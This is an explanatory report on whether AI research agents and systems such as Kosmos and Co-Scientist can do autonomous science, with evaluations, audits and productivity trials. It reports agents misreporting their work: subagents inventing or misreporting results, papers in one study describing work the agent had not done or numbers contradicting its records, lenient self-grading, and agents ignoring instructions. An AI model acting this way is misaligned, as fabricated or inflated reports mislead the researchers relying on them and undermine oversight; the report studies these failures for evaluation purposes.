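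In the TabPFN study, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat general-purpose methods, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed a general-purpose alarm, but Nguyen considered it a copy of one published method or a fraction of another. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

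The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their computing environments and wrote code to reproduce every result. The literature reviews impressed both authors, who found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. Africa also found one result significant: a model could pick up the style of a badly behaved model without giving very harmful answers.

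Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. That is a much better record than in AutoResearchEval, where reports often exaggerated their findings. The main agent had explicit instructions to check its subagents' work, which probably helped.

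### How one run went

The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. More than 100 hours remained, but it never changed its approach again. It settled on a negative result about 40 hours earlier than planned.

When four rented machines kept crashing, the agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. It then sent a first draft to the AI reviewers and went through ten rounds of revision, each ending in a "weak reject". At one point, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

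The agent finished with three and a half hours left. After the extension, it revised the paper again and submitted it two hours before the new deadline. Its own reviewer still recommended a weak reject, and 59% of the model budget was unspent.

### Five failures

Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures from the logs that recurred in both runs. One was poor judgment about what makes a study publishable. The agents tested good ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, rejected them, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Each agent also started with its most ambitious idea and rejected ideas too quickly, so it ended up with its least interesting one.

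The agents also responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. In its last review of the personas paper, the subagent raised two of Africa's main objections, calling the traits "hand-picked" and asking how a fixed list of words could measure verbosity. But the reviews mixed serious problems with many small ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. They narrowed their claims until they could call the paper honest. Africa noticed that the hypotheses became "narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

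The agents also did not start over when an approach failed. They could have handed the problem to a subagent with no memory of the earlier attempts, but they rarely did. The TabPFN agent instead changed its goal from building an alarm to arguing that no such alarm could exist. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they required a paper and did not allow the agent to report failure.

Both agents managed their resources badly, although they could check their spending and the time at any point. The personas agent used just over a third of its model budget. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn how long work takes from human writing, so they underestimate how much they could do in a few more hours.

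Finally, the agents did not always follow their instructions. They were supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had done enough. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The main text of the personas paper had no charts of its results, while the original paper had 15 figures.

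### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same time limit and budget. Whenever the agent stopped early, the harness restarted it and gave it a new review of its paper.

This agent again made no original contribution, ran experiments that were too small and submitted a paper with badly formatted figures. The first agent had spent its money too slowly, but this one used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. The agent did make one important improvement. It found and used a dataset with a real change in the data, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

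The repeat makes it less likely that a fault in OpenClaw explains the poor papers. It covered only one question, though, and the team spent less time adapting Codex than OpenClaw. Kirgis and colleagues also judged this run themselves and did not publish scores from the original authors.

### How much weight can two papers bear?

Before the experiment, the team asked 12 of its collaborators how likely an agent was to write a paper that the original authors would at least weakly accept. The median answer was 30%. If that were the true rate and the two results were independent, the chance of two rejections would be 49% (0.7 × 0.7). The scores alone therefore can't distinguish an agent that never succeeds from one that succeeds on 30% of such questions.

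The logs are more informative than the scores because the same weaknesses appeared in all five runs, including two pilots without extended reasoning. The team's paper *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) defends this kind of evidence. It argues that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to specify and mark, and that studying a few messy tasks closely can reveal what benchmarks miss. But the people who read the logs knew how the runs had ended, so they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than others.

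The graders were not neutral either. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and they were coauthors of the evaluation. Africa wrote in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", but added that this would not belong in a real review. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unmistakably poor, and they have released the reviews and much of the other material so that other experts can judge. The objections to the word list and to the "proof by example" don't depend on preferring another approach. Bias could have lowered the scores somewhat, but it probably didn't turn two good papers into rejections.

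A more serious problem is that no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors had months and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues respond that they set only one question from each paper, and that the agents left much of their budget unused. But a capable doctoral student might also have failed to write a NeurIPS paper in six days, so the test is better evidence of whether agents can replace a research project than of how they compare with a person under the same conditions.

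The core team has also argued publicly that runaway AI progress is unlikely to be imminent. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that this view could have influenced their work, and they want people who disagree to join the core team for future tests. Some results went against expectations. For example, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered one survey question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen.

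### Results from newer models

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both have stronger successors. Kirgis and colleagues have announced a larger study with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

The closest test of newer models is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from October. The researchers asked ten scientists, most of them with ties to American national laboratories, to suggest unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One suggestion was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output becomes useless. The scientists also listed criteria for a good follow-up paper, which the agents could read in advance. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted any that stopped too early.

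Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the paper reported work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. The researchers also saw agents judging their own work leniently, continuing with failing approaches and reducing the scope of the task, much as in the shadow evaluations.

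The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single condition. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, including its own, and had the best integrity record of the models tested. A model may be lenient towards its own work, so the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is encouraging but uncertain. The finding that no paper met all the scientists' conditions is stronger evidence, because leniency should have helped Astra pass.

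A result from November suggests the opposite. In Xuan (2026), *REE*, agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working solution to each of 100 problems from active research in five broad areas of science. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. On average, they overtook the experts within two hours. But the agents had a starting solution and a score to improve, as in other verifiable tasks, and their best solutions mostly adapted or combined known methods. In the shadow evaluations and *Into the Unknown*, the agent also had to decide what would count as evidence.

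Agents can also struggle when they have a score but each experiment is slow. In *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026), three low-cost models ran a simulated greenhouse for a year on each of 48 sites and did clearly worse than a standard statistical method for choosing experiments. The agents planted in two batches, so nothing they measured during a season changed what they planted. Stronger models might have planned better.

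*Real science is harder than benchmarks* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written papers with human studies in the natural sciences. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the study used specialised research systems and had experts grade the AI-written papers against the published originals. This design can test more fields, but an agent may already know a published answer, and the graders had not spent months on the question.

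The agent did not choose its own question in any of these tests. Fujimura asked agents to choose, and found that their choices depended heavily on a sentence or two of instructions. With no field specified, the agent picked a probability puzzle and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours allowed. When told to work on computer science, one agent proposed 15 questions, seven of them about storage, caching and similar constraints that its own instructions had placed on it. After Fujimura suggested looking for problems in society, 14 of the next 15 ideas were about subjects such as food, energy and health. Other instructions changed at the same time, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a person who sets only a broad area still strongly influences what the agent studies.

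### Is the gap built into current systems?

In a May 2026 position paper on the natural sciences, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argue that more computing power and better harnesses won't be enough for autonomous discovery. They accept that it is more feasible in mathematics, where results are easy to check.

Bisht and colleagues' main example is the search for a solid material that carries lithium ions in a battery. An AI system can look for materials that conduct well, but someone first has to decide whether conductivity or manufacturing is the bigger obstacle to these batteries. Bisht and colleagues think AI pulls research towards whatever is easy to measure. Published papers also leave out much of what laboratories know, such as which recipes fail and which materials several groups have given up on.

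Their third concern is training on human preferences, which they say pushes models towards familiar answers. When they asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses, the answers were similar in meaning. They also object that most scientific benchmarks test single predictions and include no physical experiment that could correct the model.

They argue that a harness cannot solve these problems because people choose the research question before the harness starts, a search tool can't find knowledge that nobody wrote down, and a critic agent can only choose among ideas the model has produced. They cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues in which the model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the harness for 1.5%. That result is hard to generalise, since Google Cloud's audit of five research systems found large differences between harnesses running the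 same model. But the audit measured whether papers matched the work behind them, which a harness can check more easily than whether an idea is good.

The shadow evaluations only partly support this argument. Their experiments ran on computers, so slow laboratory work can't explain the failures. The agents' early ideas resembled the experts', so a shortage of reasonable hypotheses wasn't the main problem either. Bisht and colleagues also suggest that models don't learn when to abandon a hypothesis because papers rarely describe abandoned work. The agents in the shadow evaluations did judge this badly, giving up their best ideas too soon and holding on to their last one too long.

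Bisht and colleagues do not claim that the gap is permanent. They recommend training models against scientific simulations and giving agents a lasting record of their beliefs, updated as evidence comes in. They also describe a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists. That suggests developers could supply some of the missing knowledge by collecting unpublished results like these.

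One of their recommendations resembles a new harness described in *Pro² Agent*, from Google and Johns Hopkins University. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that agents get stuck because they keep editing code without recording what they understand about the problem. Their agent keeps a list of what is preventing success and which solutions might help. In the TabPFN study, such a list might have included "all our data changes are artificial", which would have given the agent a reason to find real data before declaring the problem impossible.

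Cong Lu, a co-creator of The AI Scientist, told *Nature* that the shadow evaluations gave the agent too few guardrails, and that a more restrictive harness could easily fix some of the problems (*AI isn't ready to research itself*, 2026). Ordinary code could clearly enforce the page limit and the minimum exploration time, but it is less clear that a harness could easily fix poor judgment. After the pilots, Kirgis and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 redesign the harness to prevent the failures they had seen. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to solve the underlying problems.

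Better models may help more. Runs with extended reasoning produced better literature reviews and clearer papers than the pilots did, although the main failures remained. Kapoor told *Nature* that the agents lacked scientific originality, but said that several coauthors disagreed and were more optimistic about the technology.

If the AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could also use their verdicts to train agents to produce it. The reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the shadow evaluations couldn't establish whether they can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

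## Have the discoveries credited to these systems held up?

Judging a whole paper takes expertise, but a single discovery can sometimes be tested more directly. Other scientists can reanalyse the data behind a claim, which exposes mistakes in the analysis but does not show whether the same pattern would appear in new data. A laboratory experiment produces new data, but it takes time and money. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof line by line. Discoveries credited to AI systems since 2025 have been tested in all three ways, and the mathematical ones are the most secure.

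### How Kosmos looks for discoveries

A scientist gives Kosmos, Edison Scientific's research system, an existing dataset and a broad objective, and the system runs for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a run as a series of cycles. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten tasks in parallel, some for data-analysis agents and others for literature-search agents. It adds summaries of their results to a shared record, which Edison calls a "world model", so no single agent has to hold the whole investigation in its context window. Kosmos then uses the record to choose the next tasks.

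In one run, Kosmos tried to explain why ageing harms neurons in the entorhinal cortex, one of the first parts of the brain that Alzheimer's disease affects. An analysis agent found that in old mice these neurons used a gene called *Atp10a* more than similar neurons elsewhere did. A literature agent linked the gene to the survival of neurons. Kosmos then found that the gene became less active with age, and that related genes did not make up for the loss because nine of them also became less active. These genes produce flippases, enzymes that keep a chemical "eat me" signal off the outside of a cell. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons lose their flippases and display the signal, and the brain's immune cells then eat them.

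In an average run, the agents did 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, executing 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final reports links to a paper or to the code behind it.

### The accuracy of 102 statements

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked scientists to classify each one as supported or refuted. The scientists could not use Kosmos's code or the papers it cited, so they repeated the analyses and searched the literature themselves. For interpretations, they were told to assume the results were correct and to judge only whether the conclusion reasonably followed. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

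| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

A 95% confidence interval for the overall accuracy, based on 102 statements, is roughly 71% to 86%. For the 19 interpretations, it is about 36% to 77%. The real uncertainty is larger because all the statements came from three reports that the team considered representative, and one early mistake can make several statements in the same report wrong.

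One refuted statement described a very strong link between two substances in the brains of mice. The agent had apparently mixed up the values for some of the animals, and the scientist who redid the analysis found only a weak link that could easily be due to chance. In a refuted interpretation, Kosmos suggested that a shift in the brain fats of cooled mice might help to protect cell membranes in the cold. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of fats in their brains, compared with 30.0% in mice kept warm. The evaluator doubted that such a small difference mattered, especially since the untreated mice fell in between.

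Rodriques and Hinks (2025) wrote in the launch announcement, *Kosmos*, that 79.4% of the system's conclusions were accurate. That overstates the result, since the figure covers all the statements, most of which were analysis results or facts from the literature. Evaluators rejected about two in five of the interpretations, which are the closest thing to conclusions. Mitchener and colleagues think the main reason is that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important.

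Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims. If 79.4% of claims are accurate, about five will be wrong. The links let a scientist trace each claim. But Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to tell which claims are accurate, new and important, so an expert has to spend a lot of time on each report.

These figures also describe an older system. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Edison has since rebuilt Kosmos around a single agent that writes code, consults the user as it works and can call on other agents. The paper refers to the 2025 version as "Legacy Kosmos". The new version may well be more accurate, but that would need a new test.

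### Six months of work in a day

Edison's best-known claim is that Kosmos can do in a day what would take a scientist six months. The figure comes from seven users' estimates, which averaged 6.14 months with a standard deviation of 2.49. With so few answers, the average is uncertain by more than two months in either direction.

Kosmos's users read a finished report, imagined that their laboratory had received the data on 1 January, and estimated how long it would have taken to produce similar findings without AI. Nobody timed a scientist doing the same work, and the time needed is hard to judge once the answer is known. Several of the scientists who evaluated Kosmos's output are also coauthors of the paper. Rodriques and Hinks themselves call human estimates of time saved "intrinsically suspect" and offer two other arguments.

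One is a calculation from the amount of work in a run. If a scientist needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to carry out an analysis, then:

- 1,500 papers × 0.25 hours = 375 hours
- 166 analyses × 2 hours = 332 hours
- 707 hours ÷ 174 working hours a month = about 4.1 months

This total measures how much Kosmos did, including its dead ends. More than half of it is reading, and few scientists would read 1,500 papers to answer one question about one dataset.

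Their other argument is better because it uses work that people really did. Three of the findings Kosmos reproduced had originally taken about four months each, although Rodriques and Hinks acknowledge that they don't know how much of that time went into the findings. None of the three estimates subtracts the time an expert needs to check the report.

### Seven discoveries from existing data

Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries, three of which reproduce earlier human findings. In the study of cooled mice, Kosmos received the data before the original researchers had published their results. Like them, it concluded that cooling mainly changed how the brain handles the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and its estimates for the 15 most affected substances were almost identical to theirs. This is good evidence that Kosmos can carry out an expert's analysis without seeing the expert's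 answer. But both analyses used the same 17 mice, so the agreement can't show whether the finding would hold in other mice.

In a study of solar cells, Kosmos reached the same conclusion as the original researchers, that humidity during heating had the greatest effect on performance. It also found that the cells' current fell as the amount of solvent vapour in the air rose, which the researchers had not reported. They went back to their data and confirmed it.

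The third reproduction, on patterns in the wiring of brains, is less clear-cut because the original paper was online early enough to have been in the models' training data. Mitchener and colleagues repeated the run with older models and got the same main results, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

One of the four discoveries presented as new contributions concerns SOD2, a protein that may protect the heart from scarring. As with the 102 statements, the statistics were more reliable than the explanation. Kosmos used inherited differences in protein levels as a kind of natural experiment and identified 32 proteins that seemed to affect scarring. A separate human analysis also identified 32, including 31 of the same proteins. Kosmos then suggested that one genetic variant might change SOD2 levels by disrupting a site where a small RNA molecule attaches, but the variant does not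 overlap with any predicted site for that molecule.

The flippase finding has somewhat better support because it has been tested on new data. A second set of mice showed smaller changes of the same kind, and human brains showed a similar trend. But Edison's own data-analysis agent, which was given Kosmos's claim and told to test it, did much of this checking. All five of its runs on the second set of mice supported the claim, as did four of five on the human data, but the runs on each dataset are not independent confirmations because the same agent analysed the same data. In November 2025 Edison was still testing the finding in the laboratory.

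People also helped shape some of the discoveries. For a finding on the order of events in Alzheimer's disease, the team compared a report written after eight cycles with one written after 35, preferred the earlier one, and wrote new titles and summaries for Kosmos to build on. Rodriques and Hinks say they often run Kosmos several times on the same objective because it goes down "rabbit holes". As with accepted papers, a list of successes is more informative if readers know how many attempts produced it.

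### An audit with random genes

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently tested Kosmos on three problems in radiation biology. They rebuilt each analysis and checked whether randomly picked genes would have done as well as the ones Kosmos had chosen.

This comparison is useful because the activity of many genes rises and falls together. In a fast-growing tumour, for example, hundreds of genes become more active at once. Almost any set that includes some of them may help predict how a patient will do, so a better-than-chance prediction is not necessarily a discovery about those particular genes.

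| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random genes or sets that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of the gene *CDO1* predicts how strongly radiation switches on a group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% |
| Activity of the gene *OGT* predicts how strongly radiation suppresses another group | The same 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% |
| A set of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613 | 1.7% |
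| Activity of DNA-repair genes predicts the response of the p53 system | 4 cell lines | Rank correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% |

Nusrat and Nusrat consider *CDO1* a well-supported discovery. Only 39 of 10,000 random genes had as strong a correlation. But they tested it on the same 16 cell lines in which Kosmos had found it. If Kosmos searched thousands of genes, it would find some correlations this strong by chance, even if none of the genes had a real effect. The audit alone shows only that *CDO1* is a good candidate for an experiment on other cell lines.

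Nusrat and Nusrat call the 12-gene set uncertain. Its concordance of 0.613 means that in about 61% of the patient pairs that could be compared, the patient with the higher score relapsed first. Almost all random gene sets had a lower concordance. On another measure, how steeply the risk rose with the score, 37% of random sets performed as well. This second measure is probably less informative, because it depends on how much a score varies between patients. Still, the concordance is modest, and Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the genes mostly reflect how fast the cancer cells divide, which other gene sets can also capture.

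The claim that failed concerned p53, a protein that switches on protective genes when DNA is damaged. Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes before irradiation would have a stronger p53 response afterwards. Complete data existed for only four cell lines. Nusrat and Nusrat ranked them from 1 to 4 on the activity of five repair genes, and again on the response of nine genes that p53 controls. The rank correlation is:

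ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

For four cell lines, the divisor is 4 × 15 = 60. Suppose the lines ranked 1, 2, 3 and 4 for repair genes came 4th, 1st, 3rd and 2nd for p53 response. The squared differences are 9, 1, 0 and 4, which sum to 14, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 14) ÷ 60 = −0.40. The audit found this same correlation, which is in the opposite direction to Kosmos's claim.

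Four items can be ranked in 24 orders, and 18 of these give a correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other. Chance alone would therefore produce a result this strong 75% of the time, almost exactly the share that Nusrat and Nusrat found with random genes. Even a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance in 2 of 24 cases, or 8.3%, which is above the usual 5% threshold, so no result from these four cell lines could have supported the claim convincingly.

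Nusrat and Nusrat describe the hypothesis as refuted, but "unsupported" would be more accurate, because four cell lines are also too few to show that no relationship exists. Either way, Kosmos should have detected this flaw before writing up the idea as a discovery. Three problems are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right, but the audit required only public data and simple statistics, so users could run similar checks on their own reports.

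### Google's Co-Scientist and the missing tails

A more demanding test is to ask a system for a hypothesis and compare it with an experiment it knows nothing about. Google's Co-Scientist produces hypotheses rather than data analyses. One agent proposes ideas and another groups similar ones so that the search stays broad. A third criticises them like a peer reviewer, and a fourth runs what Google DeepMind calls an "idea tournament", comparing the hypotheses in pairs to rank them. The first ideas arrive within 15 minutes, according to the *New Scientist* article *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*

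The best-known test came from José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London. They study pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread between bacteria by exploiting *phages*, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which determines which bacteria it can enter. The puzzle was how the same cf-PICIs spread between different species.

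The Imperial team had found the answer in the laboratory but had not published it. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* explains that cf-PICIs build their own heads and take tails from unrelated phages, and that a different tail gives them access to different bacteria. The team had been thinking about the topic for more than ten years, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. When they put the question to Co-Scientist, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a way to test a system's ideas without waiting years for an experiment.

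People disagree about how original the hypothesis was. The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* introduces an interview with Penadés and Costa by saying that the system reached the hypothesis "entirely on its own". A participant in the online discussion *sparks of original thought* objects that the team had already published related work and given it to the system. Penadés has said that everything needed was already published "in different bits", and that Co-Scientist put the pieces together.

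The team's 2023 work had already narrowed the question considerably. It had shown that cf-PICIs make heads but no tails, which means they need tails from another source to enter a cell. The remaining step was to see that the tails could come from unrelated phages, which would explain how cf-PICIs spread between species. Scientists often make progress by connecting published facts in this way, so the result is useful evidence that Co-Scientist can do the same, but much weaker evidence that it could have found the answer without the earlier work.

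The test also consisted of only one question, chosen and worded by people who already knew the answer. Testing the system on a series of unpublished results, and reporting every success and failure, would give a much better idea of how often its top hypothesis is right. Penadés said the system's four other hypotheses also made sense, and that his team had started working on one they had never considered. That hypothesis would be a better test of originality, because nobody knew whether it was right when Co-Scientist proposed it.

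### Drugs, yeast and repeated experiments

In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and on Robin, the predecessor of Kosmos. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes new laboratory results for both. Co-Scientist proposed drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, some of which looked promising in tests on cancer cells. Robin suggested a drug that nobody had proposed for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

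These experiments are better evidence than a reanalysis of existing data because they could have shown that the suggestions were wrong. But a drug that works on cells in a dish may be useless or harmful in a patient, and both teams say their candidates still need preclinical and clinical tests. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many suggestions failed and how people chose the ones to test.

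The yeast system at Chalmers University of Technology, announced in September 2026, automates more of the research cycle. Wik explains that it starts with information about the yeast's genome and metabolism and with earlier studies. Language models and automated reasoning suggest questions and experiments, the robot Eve automates the laboratory work, and the system revises its ideas based on the results.

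According to the university's headline, the system "generates and validates new biological discoveries", but Wik's article does not name any of them or give a success rate. It supports the claim that the researchers have connected the steps, but gives little evidence of how good the discoveries are. Ross King, who led the study, still expects people to set the priorities and interpret the wider significance. In a review of such systems in biomedicine, Zitnik notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several of them, but that evidence for the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is often anecdotal.

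A single successful experiment is not proof for human scientists either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how researchers used Eve to recheck published claims about breast cancer, with two teams and different cell lines. They found significant evidence that 43 claims were repeatable, but found evidence of reproducibility or robustness for only 22. Discoveries by AI systems should be rechecked in the same way. The Chalmers system may be well suited to this, because a robot can repeat an experiment many times and record exactly what it did.

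### Mathematics and the value of a certain check

Mathematicians can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing a proof in a formal language that a computer can check. A *proof checker* such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and the steps already accepted, so it rejects a proof with a gap even if the accompanying prose is convincing.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) adds that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, a rate that can't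 be calculated for Kosmos because its seven discoveries were reported without a total number of attempts.

According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check. Mathematicians have to check the rest by following the argument themselves. A proof checker catches mistakes such as sign errors, which a tired reader can miss.

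A success rate of 9% would make a research assistant almost useless in many fields, because someone would have to find the good results among all the bad ones. A cheap and certain check removes most of that work. Suppose a system produces 4,000 biological hypotheses, of which 372 are true, and a laboratory tests each one with a typical experiment that detects 80% of true effects and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones:

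| | True hypotheses | False hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 372 | 3,628 |
| Confirmed by the experiment | About 298 | About 181 |

About 38% of the 479 confirmed hypotheses would be false, even though the laboratory ran all 4,000 experiments competently. A proof checker given 4,000 complete formal proofs would accept the valid ones and reject the rest, using very little computation.

Post-hoc selection also stops being a problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts the model made before finding it. Developers can therefore let a system try as many ideas as they can pay for. AlphaEvolve improves programs in the same way.

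The check applies only to the formal statement, so someone has to make sure that statement means the same as the original problem. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Reading a statement and its definitions is usually much quicker than checking a long proof, but it takes someone who understands the subject. The check also doesn't show whether a theorem is interesting or whether its proof explains anything.

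Google DeepMind's number theory result of 2 December 2026 shows another limit. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but some larger number systems lack this property. In a system that includes √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). A system's *class group* measures how badly this property fails, and the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts how often different class groups occur.

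Radar Digital (December 2026) reports in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* that a team of agents running an internal version of Gemini 4 proved one case of the conjecture, and that a computer checked the main theorems. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents. The check settles whether the theorems are true, but not how much the proof owed to Pagano's guidance or whether the agents would have found it without him.

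## How much do they speed up researchers' work?

An agent can contribute to a discovery without saving anyone much time, because people still have to set up the work, wait for results and check them. AI companies and outside researchers measure the effect in four ways, and the answers can differ widely. For the ecologist who studies birds at dusk, the four measures might look like this:

| Measure | In the bird study | What it can miss |
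|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Agents run for 30 hours a week | They may spend those hours on failed runs |
| Output | The ecologist tests 40 classifiers instead of 4 | Most of the 40 may be pointless |
| Success on assigned tasks | Agents finish 7 of 10 tasks without help | Someone has to find out which 3 failed |
| Pace of progress | The ecologist solves the dusk problem in three weeks instead of six | A faster computer may explain part of the gain |

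The pace of progress is the only direct evidence of whether science is moving faster. It is also the hardest to measure, because each study is done only once and nobody knows how long it would have taken without AI.

### Why a tenfold gain shrinks

Suppose the bird study takes 100 hours, half spent on code and half on reading, discussion and interpretation. An agent that makes the coding ten times as fast saves 45 hours, so the study takes 55 hours and is only 1.8 times as fast overall. If the ecologist then needs 10 hours to check the agent's code, the overall speedup falls to 1.5 times.

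If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall gain if that share is 10 times as fast | Overall gain if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 20.00 |

The formula holds only if researchers keep doing the same study. When coding takes less time, they may run more experiments, in which case the study takes as long as before but may be better.

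### Trials with programmers

A randomised trial can measure time saved without relying on anyone's impression. The best-known one comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on large projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools.

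The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to shorten their work time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened it by about 20%.

The slowdown was found with tools from early 2025 and is now out of date. But the mistaken belief is still relevant, since many later claims rest on people's own estimates, including Edison's claim that a Kosmos run does six months of work.

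METR then ran a follow-up with newer tools, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the new data. Programmers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks on which it would have helped most. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

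### OpenAI's automated research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not mention speed, and people still choose the research questions.

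Much of the published evidence measures how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so four agents running in parallel for two hours count as one, regardless of what they produce. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the figure as more than three days of research output per human day, a much stronger claim than the data support.

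Use also varied widely. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown considerably, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone. Its data on requests for technical help are better evidence of time saved. Researchers posted less often in a main support channel, and one team stopped holding help sessions, which gave it time to improve its systems.

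OpenAI measured success on tasks by having an agent classify the outcomes of its researchers' sessions, excluding those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. The company's definition includes human direction, but a researcher who has to keep steering an agent saves less than the full four to eight hours.

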